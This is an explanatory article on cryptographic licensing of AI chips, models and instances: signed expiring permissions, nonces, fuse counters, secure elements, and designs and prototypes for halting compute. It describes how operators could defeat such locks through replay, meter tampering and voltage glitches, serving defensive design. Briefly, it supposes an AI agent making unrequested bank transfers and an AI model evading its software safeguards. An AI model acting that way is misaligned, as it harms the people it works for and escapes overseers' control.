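# Cryptographic licensing of AI deployment: periodic authorisation, attestation and revocation

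## What a cryptographic licence for AI is

A cryptographic licence is a digitally signed message that permits a particular AI chip, copy of an AI model or running AI system to work for a limited time or a limited amount of use. If nobody renews the permission before it runs out, the hardware stops. Researchers and think tanks have proposed such licences to control who runs powerful AI and on what terms. No known scheme of this kind governs AI deployment today, but there are designs, a few demonstrations, and commercial products that do something similar for other purposes.

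Suppose a company runs an AI model on a server in its own building. The server's permission to run the model is about to expire, so it sends a short request to an authority, such as a national regulator. The regulator checks the company, finds no reason to object, and returns a signed permission that lasts seven days. The server verifies the signature and keeps running the model. A week later, the regulator has changed its mind and doesn't send a new permission. The old one expires and the model stops, even if the company wants to keep running it.

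Seven days is roughly the right length for a licence. An early technical design, Petrie (2024), *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, includes a sample licence that grants one chip 10^15 clock cycles. A chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second uses those up in just under a week.

### The exchange, piece by piece

The regulator holds two matching numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. It uses the private key to calculate a third number, the digital signature, from the message. Anyone with the public key can then calculate whether the signature fits the message. The server can therefore recognise a genuine permission without being able to forge one. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) emphasises that a chip storing only a public key contains no secret for its owner to extract. The arrangement assumes that nobody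 can work out the private key from the public one, and Petrie lists a future break of that kind, perhaps by quantum computer, among the risks.

The signature covers a *hash* of the message, a short, fixed-length number that a standard algorithm can compute from any file. If the company changes "7 days" to "70 days", the hash changes completely and the old signature no longer matches. Hashes also identify software, because a machine can hash a huge model file and compare the result with an approved value.

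A signed permission is a file that is easy to copy, so the company could save Monday's permission and reuse it every week indefinitely. To prevent this, the server includes a *nonce*, a number it uses only once, in each request, and the regulator signs the nonce along with the permission. The server accepts only a reply that contains the nonce it has just generated. Petrie's 2025 design uses random 128-bit nonces. After 36 trillion licences, Petrie's figure for a million chips over five years, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 1 in 10^25.

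The regulator also needs to tell a genuine chip from a laptop that imitates one. A chip can carry its own private key, and the manufacturer can sign a statement that the matching public key belongs to a chip with a particular serial number. A signed statement about who owns a key is called a *certificate*. Web browsers use certificates to tell a bank's site from a fake. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, instead uses "certificate" for the licence itself. Unlike the regulator's public key, the chip's private key is a secret stored inside the operator's machine, so a patient owner with good equipment might be able to extract it and undermine a scheme that relies on it.

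Code does all this checking, and the company could try to replace it. On a chip the relevant code is *firmware*, the low-level software that starts first and controls the hardware directly. Many chips already run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, a feature known as Secure Boot. The manufacturer builds the key for checking that signature into the chip, where later software cannot alter it. The key is part of the *root of trust*, the component on which every later check depends. In Petrie's 2024 design, this fixed key authenticates the firmware, the firmware contains the regulator's public key, and that key authenticates the licence. The 2025 design shortens the chain by wiring the regulator's public key into the circuit.

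None of this requires the chip to be online. The operator can carry the messages, and Petrie suggests that in the simplest case the licence application could be sent by email. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes using a physical drive to deliver licences to isolated chips.

### The parties, and what each must be trusted to do

The authority must sign licences only for the right operators, and it must guard its private key. Anyone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie notes that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stop working permanently. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, allows for either the chip's manufacturer or a regulator to be the authority. Petrie thinks it should probably not be the manufacturer, which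 would have a commercial motive to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer. The manufacturer's servers could still distribute the licences.

The scheme requires almost no trust in the operator, which owns or runs the hardware. The operator relays messages, and if it drops one, its own chip stops. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that much of chip security has aimed to protect the user's secrets from attackers, whereas here the user may be the attacker.

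The scheme relies mostly on trusting the hardware maker to build a check that the operator cannot bypass, install the correct public key, and never sign firmware that omits the check. A single bribed employee could defeat these protections. Petrie proposes auditing the design and taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips. Rival states may want stronger assurances. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. One remedy they propose is for each bloc to supply its own security processor, with the device locking whenever the two disagree. They advise against letting one bloc alone build the processor that governs the other's chips, because the builder could plant a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to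 restrict those chips.

The model developer has no role in a scheme that licenses only chips. If the licence covers a model, the developer has to identify that model honestly and keep unprotected copies from leaking, since these will run on any unlicensed hardware.

One company can also hold more than one of these roles. O'Gara and colleagues point to chip projects at Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, all of which also run AI at scale. Such a company might want to avoid the licence check and would also be designing the hardware that enforces it, so outside audits of that hardware would matter a lot more.

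### Other permissions that share the name

"Licence" already has several meanings in AI policy. They differ in who can physically stop the computation and whether stopping it requires the operator's cooperation.

| Permission | Who can stop the computation | Does the stop need the operator's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal licence | The operator, or officials who enter the building | Yes, short of a raid |
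| Export licence | The operator, once the chip has arrived | Yes |
| Software product key | A check inside the program | Usually, since the user controls the machine and can alter the program |
| Access through a company's API | The company that hosts the model | Not the customer's, but entirely the company's |
| Cryptographic licence | The hardware, when the authority does not renew | No, so long as the operator cannot defeat the hardware |

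A legal licence gives someone a right, and breaking its terms brings penalties afterwards but doesn't stop the chips from running. Existing AI law mostly works this way, through duties and reports. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and Ansari notes that regulators rely on figures the companies report themselves.

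Export licences have a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the US rules for selling a class of near-frontier chips to China. Firms must certify that the sales will not materially delay American orders and that total shipments to China will stay within 50 per cent of equivalent American ones. They must also identify downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. These are promises, and American officials cannot switch the chips off after delivery. O'Gara and colleagues state that the digital licence is unrelated to export approval, though one could back up the other. CNAS suggests loading exported chips with an early form of cryptographic licence tied to the terms of the export licence.

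Software product keys are the closest existing equivalent, a comparison CNAS itself makes. Software normally checks the key on a machine that the user controls, which is why people have been cracking such schemes for decades. Intel moved the check into the processor with Intel On Demand, which sold customers licences to switch on features already present in the chip. O'Gara and colleagues cite it as a deployed precedent, but it may not remain deployed for much longer. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel is discontinuing the programme and that its public code repository was archived in November 2025. Intel did show that a chip maker can build and sell such a lock, but its customers were businesses paying for extra features, and presumably few of them had reason to attack a processor with laboratory equipment.

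An API (application programming interface) lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers. The company can close a customer's account at once, and the customer has no copy of the model to fall back on. This stops customers more effectively than a chip lock can, but it does not constrain the company, because the company operates the model.

### What a licence can attach to

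The simplest thing to license is the chip. Petrie's 2024 licence contains a device number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, but no information about models. A smuggled chip stops working when its allowance runs out, which also stops any harmless programs running on it.

A licence can also attach to a stored copy of a model. The developer encrypts the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that only named devices can decrypt them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) includes this under "controlled deployment", which lets a developer place a model on someone else's hardware with its safeguards still attached. According to a Wired story excerpted by Fist (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the security startup Mithril Security demonstrated a related idea in November 2023, using the security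 module of an Intel processor in a scheme to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model.

A licence can apply more narrowly to a running instance, which is one live copy of a model with its own memory and session. Suppose a data centre runs 500 instances of the same model, and one of them, working as an agent with access to a firm's bank account, starts making transfers nobody asked for. With instance licences, the authority could decline to renew that instance's licence without affecting the other 499, which a licence on the stored weights would not allow.

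The remaining possibility is to license the workload, meaning a particular program or training run. An authority could approve workloads one at a time, as Petrie and colleagues suggest for certain training runs. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, had already proposed a far more ambitious plan in which powerful chips run only *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a written specification. The hardware checks the proof first and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

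The plan relies on the fact that a proof can be extremely hard to find but quick to check. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python checker that works for essentially all of mainstream mathematics. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the program and the proof, and a small, simple device could still catch a false proof. They compare this to drug approval, where a company has to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration before it sells a drug, except that here hardware would enforce the requirement. Nothing in their scheme expires, so the power that a licensing authority has through deciding whether to renew a licence would move to whoever writes the specification.

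They use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue for requiring proof. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events violates it, and a capable enough adversary may find that sequence. They write that with proofs and secure hardware in place, a violation becomes "provably physically impossible".

That last phrase seems too strong, because a proof covers a mathematical model of the chip, while an attacker with a laser can tamper with the chip itself. Tegmark and Omohundro's list of open problems includes bounding the error between a device and its formal model, and proving that sensors would detect every possible kind of tampering. It is also hard to state "do no serious harm" formally, unlike a simple rule such as "no access without valid credentials". They expect that deployed programs would generally not be neural networks, whose insides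 seem too messy to verify, so someone would first have to translate what a network has learned into ordinary code. The plan has no way to license neural networks as they stand, although nearly every important AI model in use is one. In 2023 they acknowledged that some components did not yet exist. AI has since become much better at finding proofs, so specification and translation are probably now the larger obstacles.

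### Where the idea came from and what it is for

Time-limited software licences and signed firmware long predate the AI debate. Two reports applied them to AI chips in January 2024, a few months after the US Commerce Department had asked for technical ideas to support its chip export rules. CNAS, which published first, used the term "operating licenses" and argued that commercial chips already had much of the necessary technology, which leading firms could harden adequately in 18 months to four years.

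Ten days later, RAND, the policy research organisation, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. Its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, is about export control objectives, and its subtitle concerns ways to exempt chips from two of the control categories. RAND called the mechanism "offline licensing". According to Ansari's summary, a chip in RAND's version drops to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expires.

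Stopping the use of diverted chips was the original aim, and it is still the most concrete one. A stolen chip would soon stop working. A smuggler would have to keep filing false applications, and if a random inspection found chips missing, the regulator could stop licensing them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper that favours such measures, expects them to reduce the number of working smuggled chips and to supplement export controls, not replace them. This modest forecast seems right, because licensing can stop only the chips that the authority knows or suspects have been diverted. A front company whose paperwork looked in order would keep receiving licences.

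Proponents also want a way to withdraw an AI model that turns out to be dangerous. Petrie presents this as a direct benefit of licensing chips, because regulators could delay new licences if a frontier system showed very dangerous capabilities. But this would also halt everything else running on the same chips. Withdrawing a single model requires a licence on the model copy or the workload. The case for some expiring permission is still fairly strong, because the full danger of a model may not come to light until long after its release, as Petrie and colleagues point out in discussing permanent approvals.

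The third aim is to enforce agreements between states. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the mechanism a "pause button": each chip gets a finite budget of computation, and a national regulator or treaty body decides whether to top it up. Petrie and colleagues add the option of requiring signatures from all, or a majority, of a set of governments. The mechanism is attractive because a state could accept limits without having to take its rival's word for compliance. But this use also needs the most secure hardware, since the operator trying to break the lock might be a government with its own chip laboratories. Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature, and in April 2026 rated hardware-enforced licensing as still requiring research and development. Ansari also objects that many states would not accept a foreign authority with the power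 to switch off their chips.

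## How a licence is requested, checked and used up

The simplest detailed design, which Petrie published in 2024, would use a firmware update to add the licence check to chips that people have already bought.

Each licence is a small file. Its *device ID* identifies one chip, and its *licence ID* is a serial number that increases with every licence the chip receives. The regulator's signature covers both IDs and the allowance of clock cycles.

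To apply for a licence, the operator reads the device IDs off its chips and sends them to the regulator, along with any details the regulator requires about the owner, location and purpose. The regulator signs one or more licences for each chip. The operator copies these into the chip's storage, ideally several at a time, so that the chip can go straight from one to the next.

### Four checks and a meter

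When the chip starts up, or when it has used up its previous allowance, it searches its storage for a licence that passes four checks:

1. The device ID in the licence matches the chip's own.
2. The licence ID is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
3. The allowance is reasonable, for instance not negative.
4. The signature fits the message and the regulator's public key, which the chip finds in its firmware.

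Since only the regulator can produce a valid signature, the third check presumably guards against the regulator's own mistakes. Computers often store −1 as the same bits as the largest unsigned number of that length. A chip that misread −1 as an unsigned 64-bit number would keep running for more than 340 years at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

If no licence passes, the chip reports an error, requests more licences and does not compute. If one passes, the chip permanently records the licence ID and then adds the allowance to a meter. Recording comes first because otherwise an operator who could block that step would get a week of use and still have an unused licence. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and searches its storage again.

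A licence for a fixed number of clock cycles lasts longer when the chip runs slower. Petrie's example of 10^15 cycles lasts 6.8 days at 1.7 billion cycles a second (1.7 GHz), but 11.6 days if the operator slows the clock to 1 GHz.

### Remembering which licences are spent

The second check works only if the chip keeps its record of used licences when the power is off, in memory that the operator cannot rewrite. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because an operator could copy its contents on Monday, use a licence all week, and then restore Monday's copy, leaving the chip with no record of the licence. Signing the records would not prevent this, because Monday's copy would also have a valid signature.

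Petrie proposes using *eFuses*, tiny links in the chip that firmware can permanently blow. Many chips already use them for rollback protection, which stops an operator from reinstalling old firmware that lacks the licence check. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of fuses to spare.

This limits how short a licence can be. Recording a new licence blows at least one fuse, so 100 spare fuses can record at most 100 licences. For the chip to last five years, each licence has to cover about 18 days, or 2.7 × 10^15 cycles. Weekly licences like the one in the example would need about 270 fuses. A chip with only 30 spare fuses would need two-month licences, and a regulator might have to wait that long to stop it.

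Restarts use up the fuses faster. The meter is in ordinary memory, so switching the chip off erases whatever remains of the current licence, and the next start uses another fuse. Even with 18-day licences, a chip that restarts every ten days would use up its 100 fuses in less than three years, after which it could record no more licences and would be useless to its owner. The 18-day minimum applies to a chip that never restarts, so a regulator would have to allow for reboots, crashes and maintenance when setting the length of a licence. Nvidia's public description of the H100, a widely used AI chip, implies that the chip has the right kind of memory, but Petrie couldn't establish how much of that memory is free.

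### Asking afresh each time

A chip without spare secure memory can use a nonce (random data used only once) instead. In the variant that Petrie sketches, the chip generates a request containing a new nonce when it starts up. The operator forwards the request to the regulator, whose server can sign at once if the regulator has already approved that chip. The chip doesn't need to store a record of old licences, because each one is valid only for a nonce that the chip has since discarded.

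Petrie made this the main method in 2025, in a design for new chips with thousands of small security circuits on each one. Every circuit issues its own nonce and starts with an allowance of zero each time the power comes on, so the authority has to sign far more licences. Petrie's calculation assumes a million chips with a thousand circuits each and two licences a day for every circuit, which comes to about 23,000 signatures a second. Weekly licences for a million whole chips would need fewer than two a second. Computers can handle either rate, but the higher one requires a large signing service that runs every day.

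| | Stored counter | Fresh nonce |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent memory | At least one fuse per licence | None |
| Connection | None while stored licences last | A message out and a reply back for every licence |
| After a power cut | The chip loses the rest of its current licence and loads the next stored one | The allowance is zero and the chip waits for a reply |
| Air-gapped site | Licences go in, and nothing has to come out after the first list of device IDs | Nonces have to come out every time |

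The most serious difference between stored licences and nonces is probably what happens after a power cut. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips loses electricity for a minute. With stored licences, the chips can restart as soon as the power returns, but with nonces they must wait for the authority. If a storm cut the power and also took down the authority's servers, the chips stay off. Petrie's main remedy for a broken connection is to issue licences that last for days, but this only protects chips that stay switched on, because a chip that has restarted has no allowance left. Petrie also suggests emergency channels, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices.

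Nonces create a different problem at an air-gapped site, which is cut off from outside networks for security. Petrie estimates that a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of them. That is roughly the output of a thousand circuits, and the 10,000 circuits Petrie also considers would produce about ten times as much. The amount is small, but security staff would have trouble approving it because random numbers look just like encrypted secrets. With stored licences, staff can inspect files on the way in and let nothing out. The drawback for the authority is that stored licences can be hoarded, whereas a nonce licence fits only the request that prompted it.

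A third arrangement combines the two methods. Each circuit builds its nonce from its own ID and a counter stored in *antifuses*, which are memory cells that, like eFuses, can be written only once. Petrie calculates that 2,000 antifuse bits would be enough for daily licences over five years. The shortage of memory is therefore mainly a problem for existing chips, since a designer can give a new chip as many antifuses as it needs. Counter-based nonces are also predictable, so an authority could sign the next ten in advance for a remote site, though this would bring back the risk of hoarding.

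### Cheating the protocol

The most obvious way for an operator to cheat is to reuse a licence. The counter prevents this as long as the chip updates it. But Petrie notes that writing to antifuses takes a high voltage from outside the security circuit, which an attacker might be able to cut off. The chip should therefore read the counter back before releasing any allowance.

Nonces have a different weakness, the random number generator. If an attacker tampered with it so that it could produce only a thousand different values, one saved reply would match a new nonce after about a thousand restarts, which a script could automate. Petrie defends against this by combining several sources of randomness, so that the attacker has to corrupt all of them.

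An operator could also try to use one licence on a thousand chips. The device ID prevents this, provided each chip has a unique ID that nobody can change. For chips that left the factory without an ID, Petrie suggests generating one at random and writing it to secure memory.

Putting the device ID in a licence alongside the nonce lets the authority control which chips run. Two chips will almost never issue the same nonce, but a nonce doesn't show which chip produced it. Suppose a company has 1,000 registered chips and 50 smuggled ones. If licences contained only nonces, the company could switch off 50 of the registered chips and submit the smuggled chips' nonces in their place. The authority would still control how many chips run, but not which ones. With device IDs in the licences, a smuggled chip would need a licence containing its own ID.

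Tampering with the meter is the hardest of these attacks to prevent. If an operator interferes with the wires that report usage, a week's licence might last a year, and every signature would still be valid. Ansari reports that the H100 already tracks operations, instructions, data transfers and power consumption, but considers these counters the weakest basis for licensing against a hostile operator. Engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware interfaces give access to them.

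The usual defence is to take several readings and compare them. If a chip's meter shows an idle week while its power supply shows a busy one, at least one reading is wrong. Petrie adds that a mismatch has to be penalised, for example by taking away the rest of the operator's current allowance, or the operator could keep trying. That penalty would also fall on an honest operator with a faulty sensor, so the designers would have to decide how much disagreement between readings to tolerate.

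Companies that sell access to models have a similar problem with billing. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) proposes one meter at the entrance to the service and another inside the software that runs the model. Both must count exactly the same number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) for every request, and their figures for total consumption must agree within a stated margin. That would catch errors and some tampering. But the same company runs both meters, so a regulator who distrusted it would learn little from their agreement, and a licensed chip therefore needs at least one meter that its operator can't adjust.

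Even an accurate meter is useless if the chip rarely checks it. Petrie suggests tying the check to operations that the chip performs constantly and that are hard to turn off.

### What to count

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. Many chips also have several clocks, and comparing them can help detect tampering. Petrie intended the design only to turn chips on or off. Regulators with other aims could choose from a longer list by O'Gara and colleagues, which includes elapsed time, energy, memory traffic, data sent between chips, and the use of particular arithmetic circuits.

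A time limit, such as "this chip may run until 1 March", is the easiest rule for a regulator to write. Enforcing it requires a clock on the chip that keeps correct time while the power is off and that the operator can't set back. The limit also expires on the same date whether the chip is busy or idle.

A licence measured in clock cycles doesn't require a trustworthy source of the date, but it has no guaranteed end date either, so a chip in a warehouse can keep its unused licences for years. Cycles are also a poor measure of work, because a newer chip can do several times as much computation in each one. A regulator who wanted to license equal amounts of computation would need a different allowance for each type of chip.

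*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes allowances measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic with decimals. Regulators already define large training runs this way, but a limit on each chip does not limit what many chips can do together. At full speed, an H100 performs about 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second, or about 6 × 10^20 in 6.8 days. About 17,000 chips, each with one licence for that amount, could together reach 10^25, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

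FLOP are less suitable for limiting deployment. A chip that generates text for one user at a time spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory and may use less than 1 per cent of its arithmetic capacity, so an allowance that would last a week in training could last well over a year. O'Gara and colleagues list separate meters for floating-point and whole-number arithmetic. If a licence restricted only one type, an operator could try to move the work to the other.

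**Queries.** A deployment licence could count requests to a model, but one query might be a one-line question and another might set an agent working for a day. An operator could also pack fifty questions into a single query. Counting tokens helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Token-as-a-Utility* needs its second meter partly because token counts leave out the conditions in which the hardware processed each request, such as how heavily loaded it was.

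The chip also has no built-in way to recognise a query. It receives a stream of matrix multiplications, and even a small language model can require hundreds of them for a single pass. Software has to mark where one request ends and the next begins, and that software normally belongs to the operator. Queries are therefore probably the easiest unit to falsify, although they most closely reflect what a model does for its users.

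*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a theoretical scheme in which the people affected by an AI agent decide how much computation it gets, and a signed licence puts their decision into effect. The licence contains a model ID, a budget, a start and end date, and a policy. It runs out when the agent uses up the budget or reaches the end date, whichever comes first. Chandra and colleagues require the budget to be in a unit the hardware can measure, such as FLOP, tokens, running time or calls to outside tools. They accept that hardware can establish how much computation a model used but not whether the result was harmful. This seems right for all of these units, since a fraud and a tax return might use the same number of operations.

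### What has been built

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware-only proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version about six. These were rough guesses, because the internal details of AI chips are not public. More than two years later, nobody appears to have published a working version. Ansari rated such licensing as still requiring research and development, a category for plausible technology that lacks working prototypes. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still described the operating licence as a proposal that would need hardening against sophisticated attacks.

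An outside researcher who wrote the licence check in three months could not install it on an H100 without the manufacturer's signature, so the delay doesn't show that Petrie's estimates were wrong. Chandra and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that hardware mechanisms of this sort "now prototype an enforcement substrate", but the sources they cite for licensing, the CNAS proposal and a Petrie design, don't report a working chip.

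The closest thing to a prototype uses an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after they buy it, without involving the manufacturer. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate between an ordinary processor and an accelerator that multiplies matrices. The processor can reach the accelerator's controls only through this gate. A separate board acts as the authority. For each job, it encrypts the complete list of twelve instructions and a sequence number, then adds a tag that only a holder of the secret key can compute.

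The gate holds the job until it has verified the entire job. It then compares the job's sequence number with the highest one it has accepted and records the new number before starting the accelerator. This closely resembles the part of Petrie's design that stops an operator from reusing a licence. If jobs arrive out of order, the gate runs the newer one and permanently rejects the older one.

El-Hadedy tested the gate with a 30-layer language model that sends 210 jobs through it on each pass. Over 100 passes, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs. It rejected all 12,600 jobs that El-Hadedy had altered and all 2,100 replays of jobs it had already released, and the next genuine job ran normally after each rejection. The check added about ten microseconds to the start of a job. The 2,100 failed replays alone rule out only a success rate above roughly 1 in 700, at 95 per cent confidence,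 but El-Hadedy also proved that, for every possible input, the gate never passes on an instruction unless the decryption circuit has reported a valid tag. These results make this part of a licensing scheme look practical, at least when the attacker has only software.

El-Hadedy leaves physical attacks out of scope, so the gate may not stop an owner with a soldering iron. The gate also loses its sequence number whenever it resets. Trusted software then has to load a new key, which invalidates all the old approvals. This avoids the need for fuses, but it works only if untrusted software can't reset the gate and load a key of its own choosing. In a licensing scheme, the operator controls the power switch and possibly everything that runs at start-up. The key is also a shared secret, so an owner who extracted it could forge approvals, whereas Petrie's chips hold only a public key. Each approval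 covers one job and has no meter or expiry date.

Two undergraduate theses at Princeton, both from April 2026, cover stopping or slowing the chip. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) presents a circuit that disables or slows a graphics processor when it receives a 64-byte command, which the circuit authenticates with a secret key and a replay counter. Forzani implemented and verified the circuit in the hardware description code of two such processors. Authentication took about 1,376 clock cycles, less than a microsecond at 1.7 GHz.

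Forzani's circuit acts only when it receives a stop command, whereas a licensed chip stops unless it receives permission to continue. Petrie and colleagues argue that only licensing is reliable against an owner, who controls what information reaches the device and can block a stop command. Forzani was concerned instead with an AI model that tries to get round its software safeguards. A stop command makes more sense in that case because the owner presumably wants it to arrive.

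Malek (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch*, looked for a way to slow a graphics processor substantially without turning it off. Cutting off sections of the fast memory that its circuits share worked in simulations, and Malek then designed a mechanism to do this while the processor is running. A licensed chip could use a similar mechanism when its allowance ran out, so the operator could still save files and shut down in an orderly way.

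Intel On Demand went much further than any of these, since customers could buy it for Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. According to TechSpot, the features that a licence could unlock included circuits for moving and analysing data and Software Guard Extensions, which isolate sensitive programs. A customer who bought no licence still had a working processor, so Intel never had to show that it could shut down a whole chip against its owner's wishes. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the scheme was unpopular and is absent from the newer Xeon 6 line.

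## The hardware that enforces the licence

A licence check in ordinary software does not work against the owner of the machine, because the owner can edit the program. They only have to change the instruction that stops the program when the licence has expired. Encrypting the program doesn't help much, since the machine has to decrypt it before running it. Signing it doesn't help either if the owner can also edit the code that checks the signature. As Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the owner could also run different software with no check in it. Every software protection depends on the layer below it, so the lowest layer has to be something the owner can't rewrite.

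### Protecting the check from the owner

With Secure Boot, that lowest layer is a short program in read-only memory that runs as soon as the chip powers on. It hashes the firmware, checks the manufacturer's signature against a key fixed in the chip, and starts the firmware only if the signature is valid. The firmware can then check the next piece of code in the same way. If an operator edits a licence check inside the firmware, the signature is no longer valid and the chip doesn't start.

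If a manufacturer adds the licence check in version 12 of the firmware, an operator could reinstall version 11, which has no check. Secure Boot would accept it because old firmware has a genuine signature too. *Rollback protection* prevents this by storing a minimum version number that can only go up, often called a ratchet. NVIDIA's *Bootloader Ratcheting*, which covers its car chips, describes how the chip compares the software's version at start-up with a number stored in fuses. The number can't go down because software can't repair a blown fuse. Fuses can also record used licences, as in Petrie's firmware design, so the two records would have to share the same limited space.

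Rollback protection doesn't make anyone install version 12. A chip still running version 11, with its ratchet at 11, has no licence check and keeps working. Petrie suggests raising the ratchet on new chips at the factory and requiring owners of existing chips to prove they have raised theirs. Security fixes have the same problem. If version 12 has a flaw that lets operators skip the check, a chip whose ratchet is at 12 can keep running that version indefinitely.

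A *secure element* is a small circuit, with its own code and memory, that runs the licence check separately from the main processor. The main processor runs whatever programs the operator gives it, so if the check ran there, a bug in the firmware that handles those programs might let the operator reach it. A secure element has fewer features and so fewer places for bugs. The Secure Enclave in iPhones and MacBooks is an everyday example (CNAS, 2024).

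None of this stops an owner from attacking the electronics directly. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack on Secure Boot is a *voltage glitch*. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the power supply at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature. On a chip without protection against glitches, the check can wrongly succeed. One defence is to repeat the check several times and compare the results.

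### What Nvidia's chips already have

Nvidia documents Secure Boot for two generations of its data-centre chips, Hopper (which includes the H100) and its successor, Blackwell. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), both have a root of trust on the chip and a key fused into each processor. Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset.

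Both generations also have a secure element. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a dedicated security processor that starts from read-only memory when the chip powers on, independently of the server's main processor. It checks a signature on the next piece of firmware, which then checks and loads the firmware that manages the chip. This processor seems the natural place for a licence check, but Nvidia would have to add the check, because the chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

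There is less evidence for rollback protection. Petrie's 2024 paper quotes an Nvidia product brief that lists it for one version of the H100. For Blackwell, Nertney and Mandakolathur include software rollback among the attacks that Nvidia's *confidential computing* mode should resist. This mode hides a customer's data from the company that runs the server. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists downgrading Hopper server firmware from 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier as unsupported in its secure modes. This could mean that the hardware blocks the downgrade or just that Nvidia won't help with it.

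None of these documents gives the number of spare fuses. But in an advisory about memory repairs, NVIDIA describes diagnostics that blow fuses to permanently switch off faulty memory channels on some Hopper chips. So at least some of these chips have fuses that can be blown long after the chip leaves the factory, as a licence counter would require.

Nvidia built these features for a different threat. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the confidential computing mode should withstand basic physical attacks, such as a device on a connector that reads the data passing through, but they treat sophisticated ones as out of scope. The mode is also optional. The kernel documentation lists it among the settings that people can change without a firmware update, so a licence check would have to run at every start, whether or not the mode is on. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an attempt to reconstruct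 how Nvidia's confidential computing works, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

### One security module

The design CNAS sketched in January 2024 is closest to existing chips. Every high-performance data-centre AI chip would contain a hardened security module. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software were valid and up to date and, where the rules required a licence, that the chip had a current one specific to it. If any check failed, the module would block the chip from operating.

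Requiring up-to-date firmware prevents an owner from running a chip on an old version, which rollback protection alone allows if the owner never updates. An owner who declined version 12 would lose the use of the chip, and if version 12 had a flaw, the manufacturer could force everyone on to version 13. CNAS judged that AI chips already had some of the components and that the rest could probably be added with moderate effort. It expected protection against physical attack to be the main difficulty.

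This design's weakness is that the whole chip depends on one decision. The module must pass its result to the rest of the chip, and an attacker who can forge that signal, or glitch the check behind it, can unlock the chip. Engineers can repeat the check and bury the wiring, but the attacker still has only one target, and a method that works on one chip will probably work on others of the same model.

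### Thousands of small blocks

Petrie's 2025 design avoids giving attackers a single target by building thousands of *security blocks* into each chip. Each block has its own random number generator, signature checker and allowance counter, and also does a small job that the chip needs. Petrie's minimal example is a switch that sends a packet of data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. When a block's allowance runs out, it stops doing its job and the chip's calculations go wrong.

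To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable the licensing function in most of the blocks without disrupting their ordinary work. Petrie would place the licence transistors right next to the working ones, so that cutting one risks damaging the other. Finished chips are usually edited with a focused ion beam, which cuts and rewires circuits with a stream of charged atoms, but most common machines are too coarse for the features on an advanced AI chip. Petrie wants to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. If each has 10,000 blocks and the attacker has to edit just over half of them, that is about 50 million edits. At one edit a minute, a single machine with enough precision would need 95 years.

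The blocks are small. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and a random number generator can take as few as 70 more. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block is enough once designers add glitch detectors and circuits that hide secrets from an attacker who measures the chip's power use. Smartcards and payment terminals use a lot of space for such defences. But Petrie's main design stores only a public key, so it has no secret to hide, and only the glitch detectors would add much. An H100 also has room for larger blocks. If each block were ten times the size, 10,000 of them would take up 5 per cent of the chip, and 1,000 would take up 0.5 per cent. Space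 therefore doesn't look like the main obstacle.

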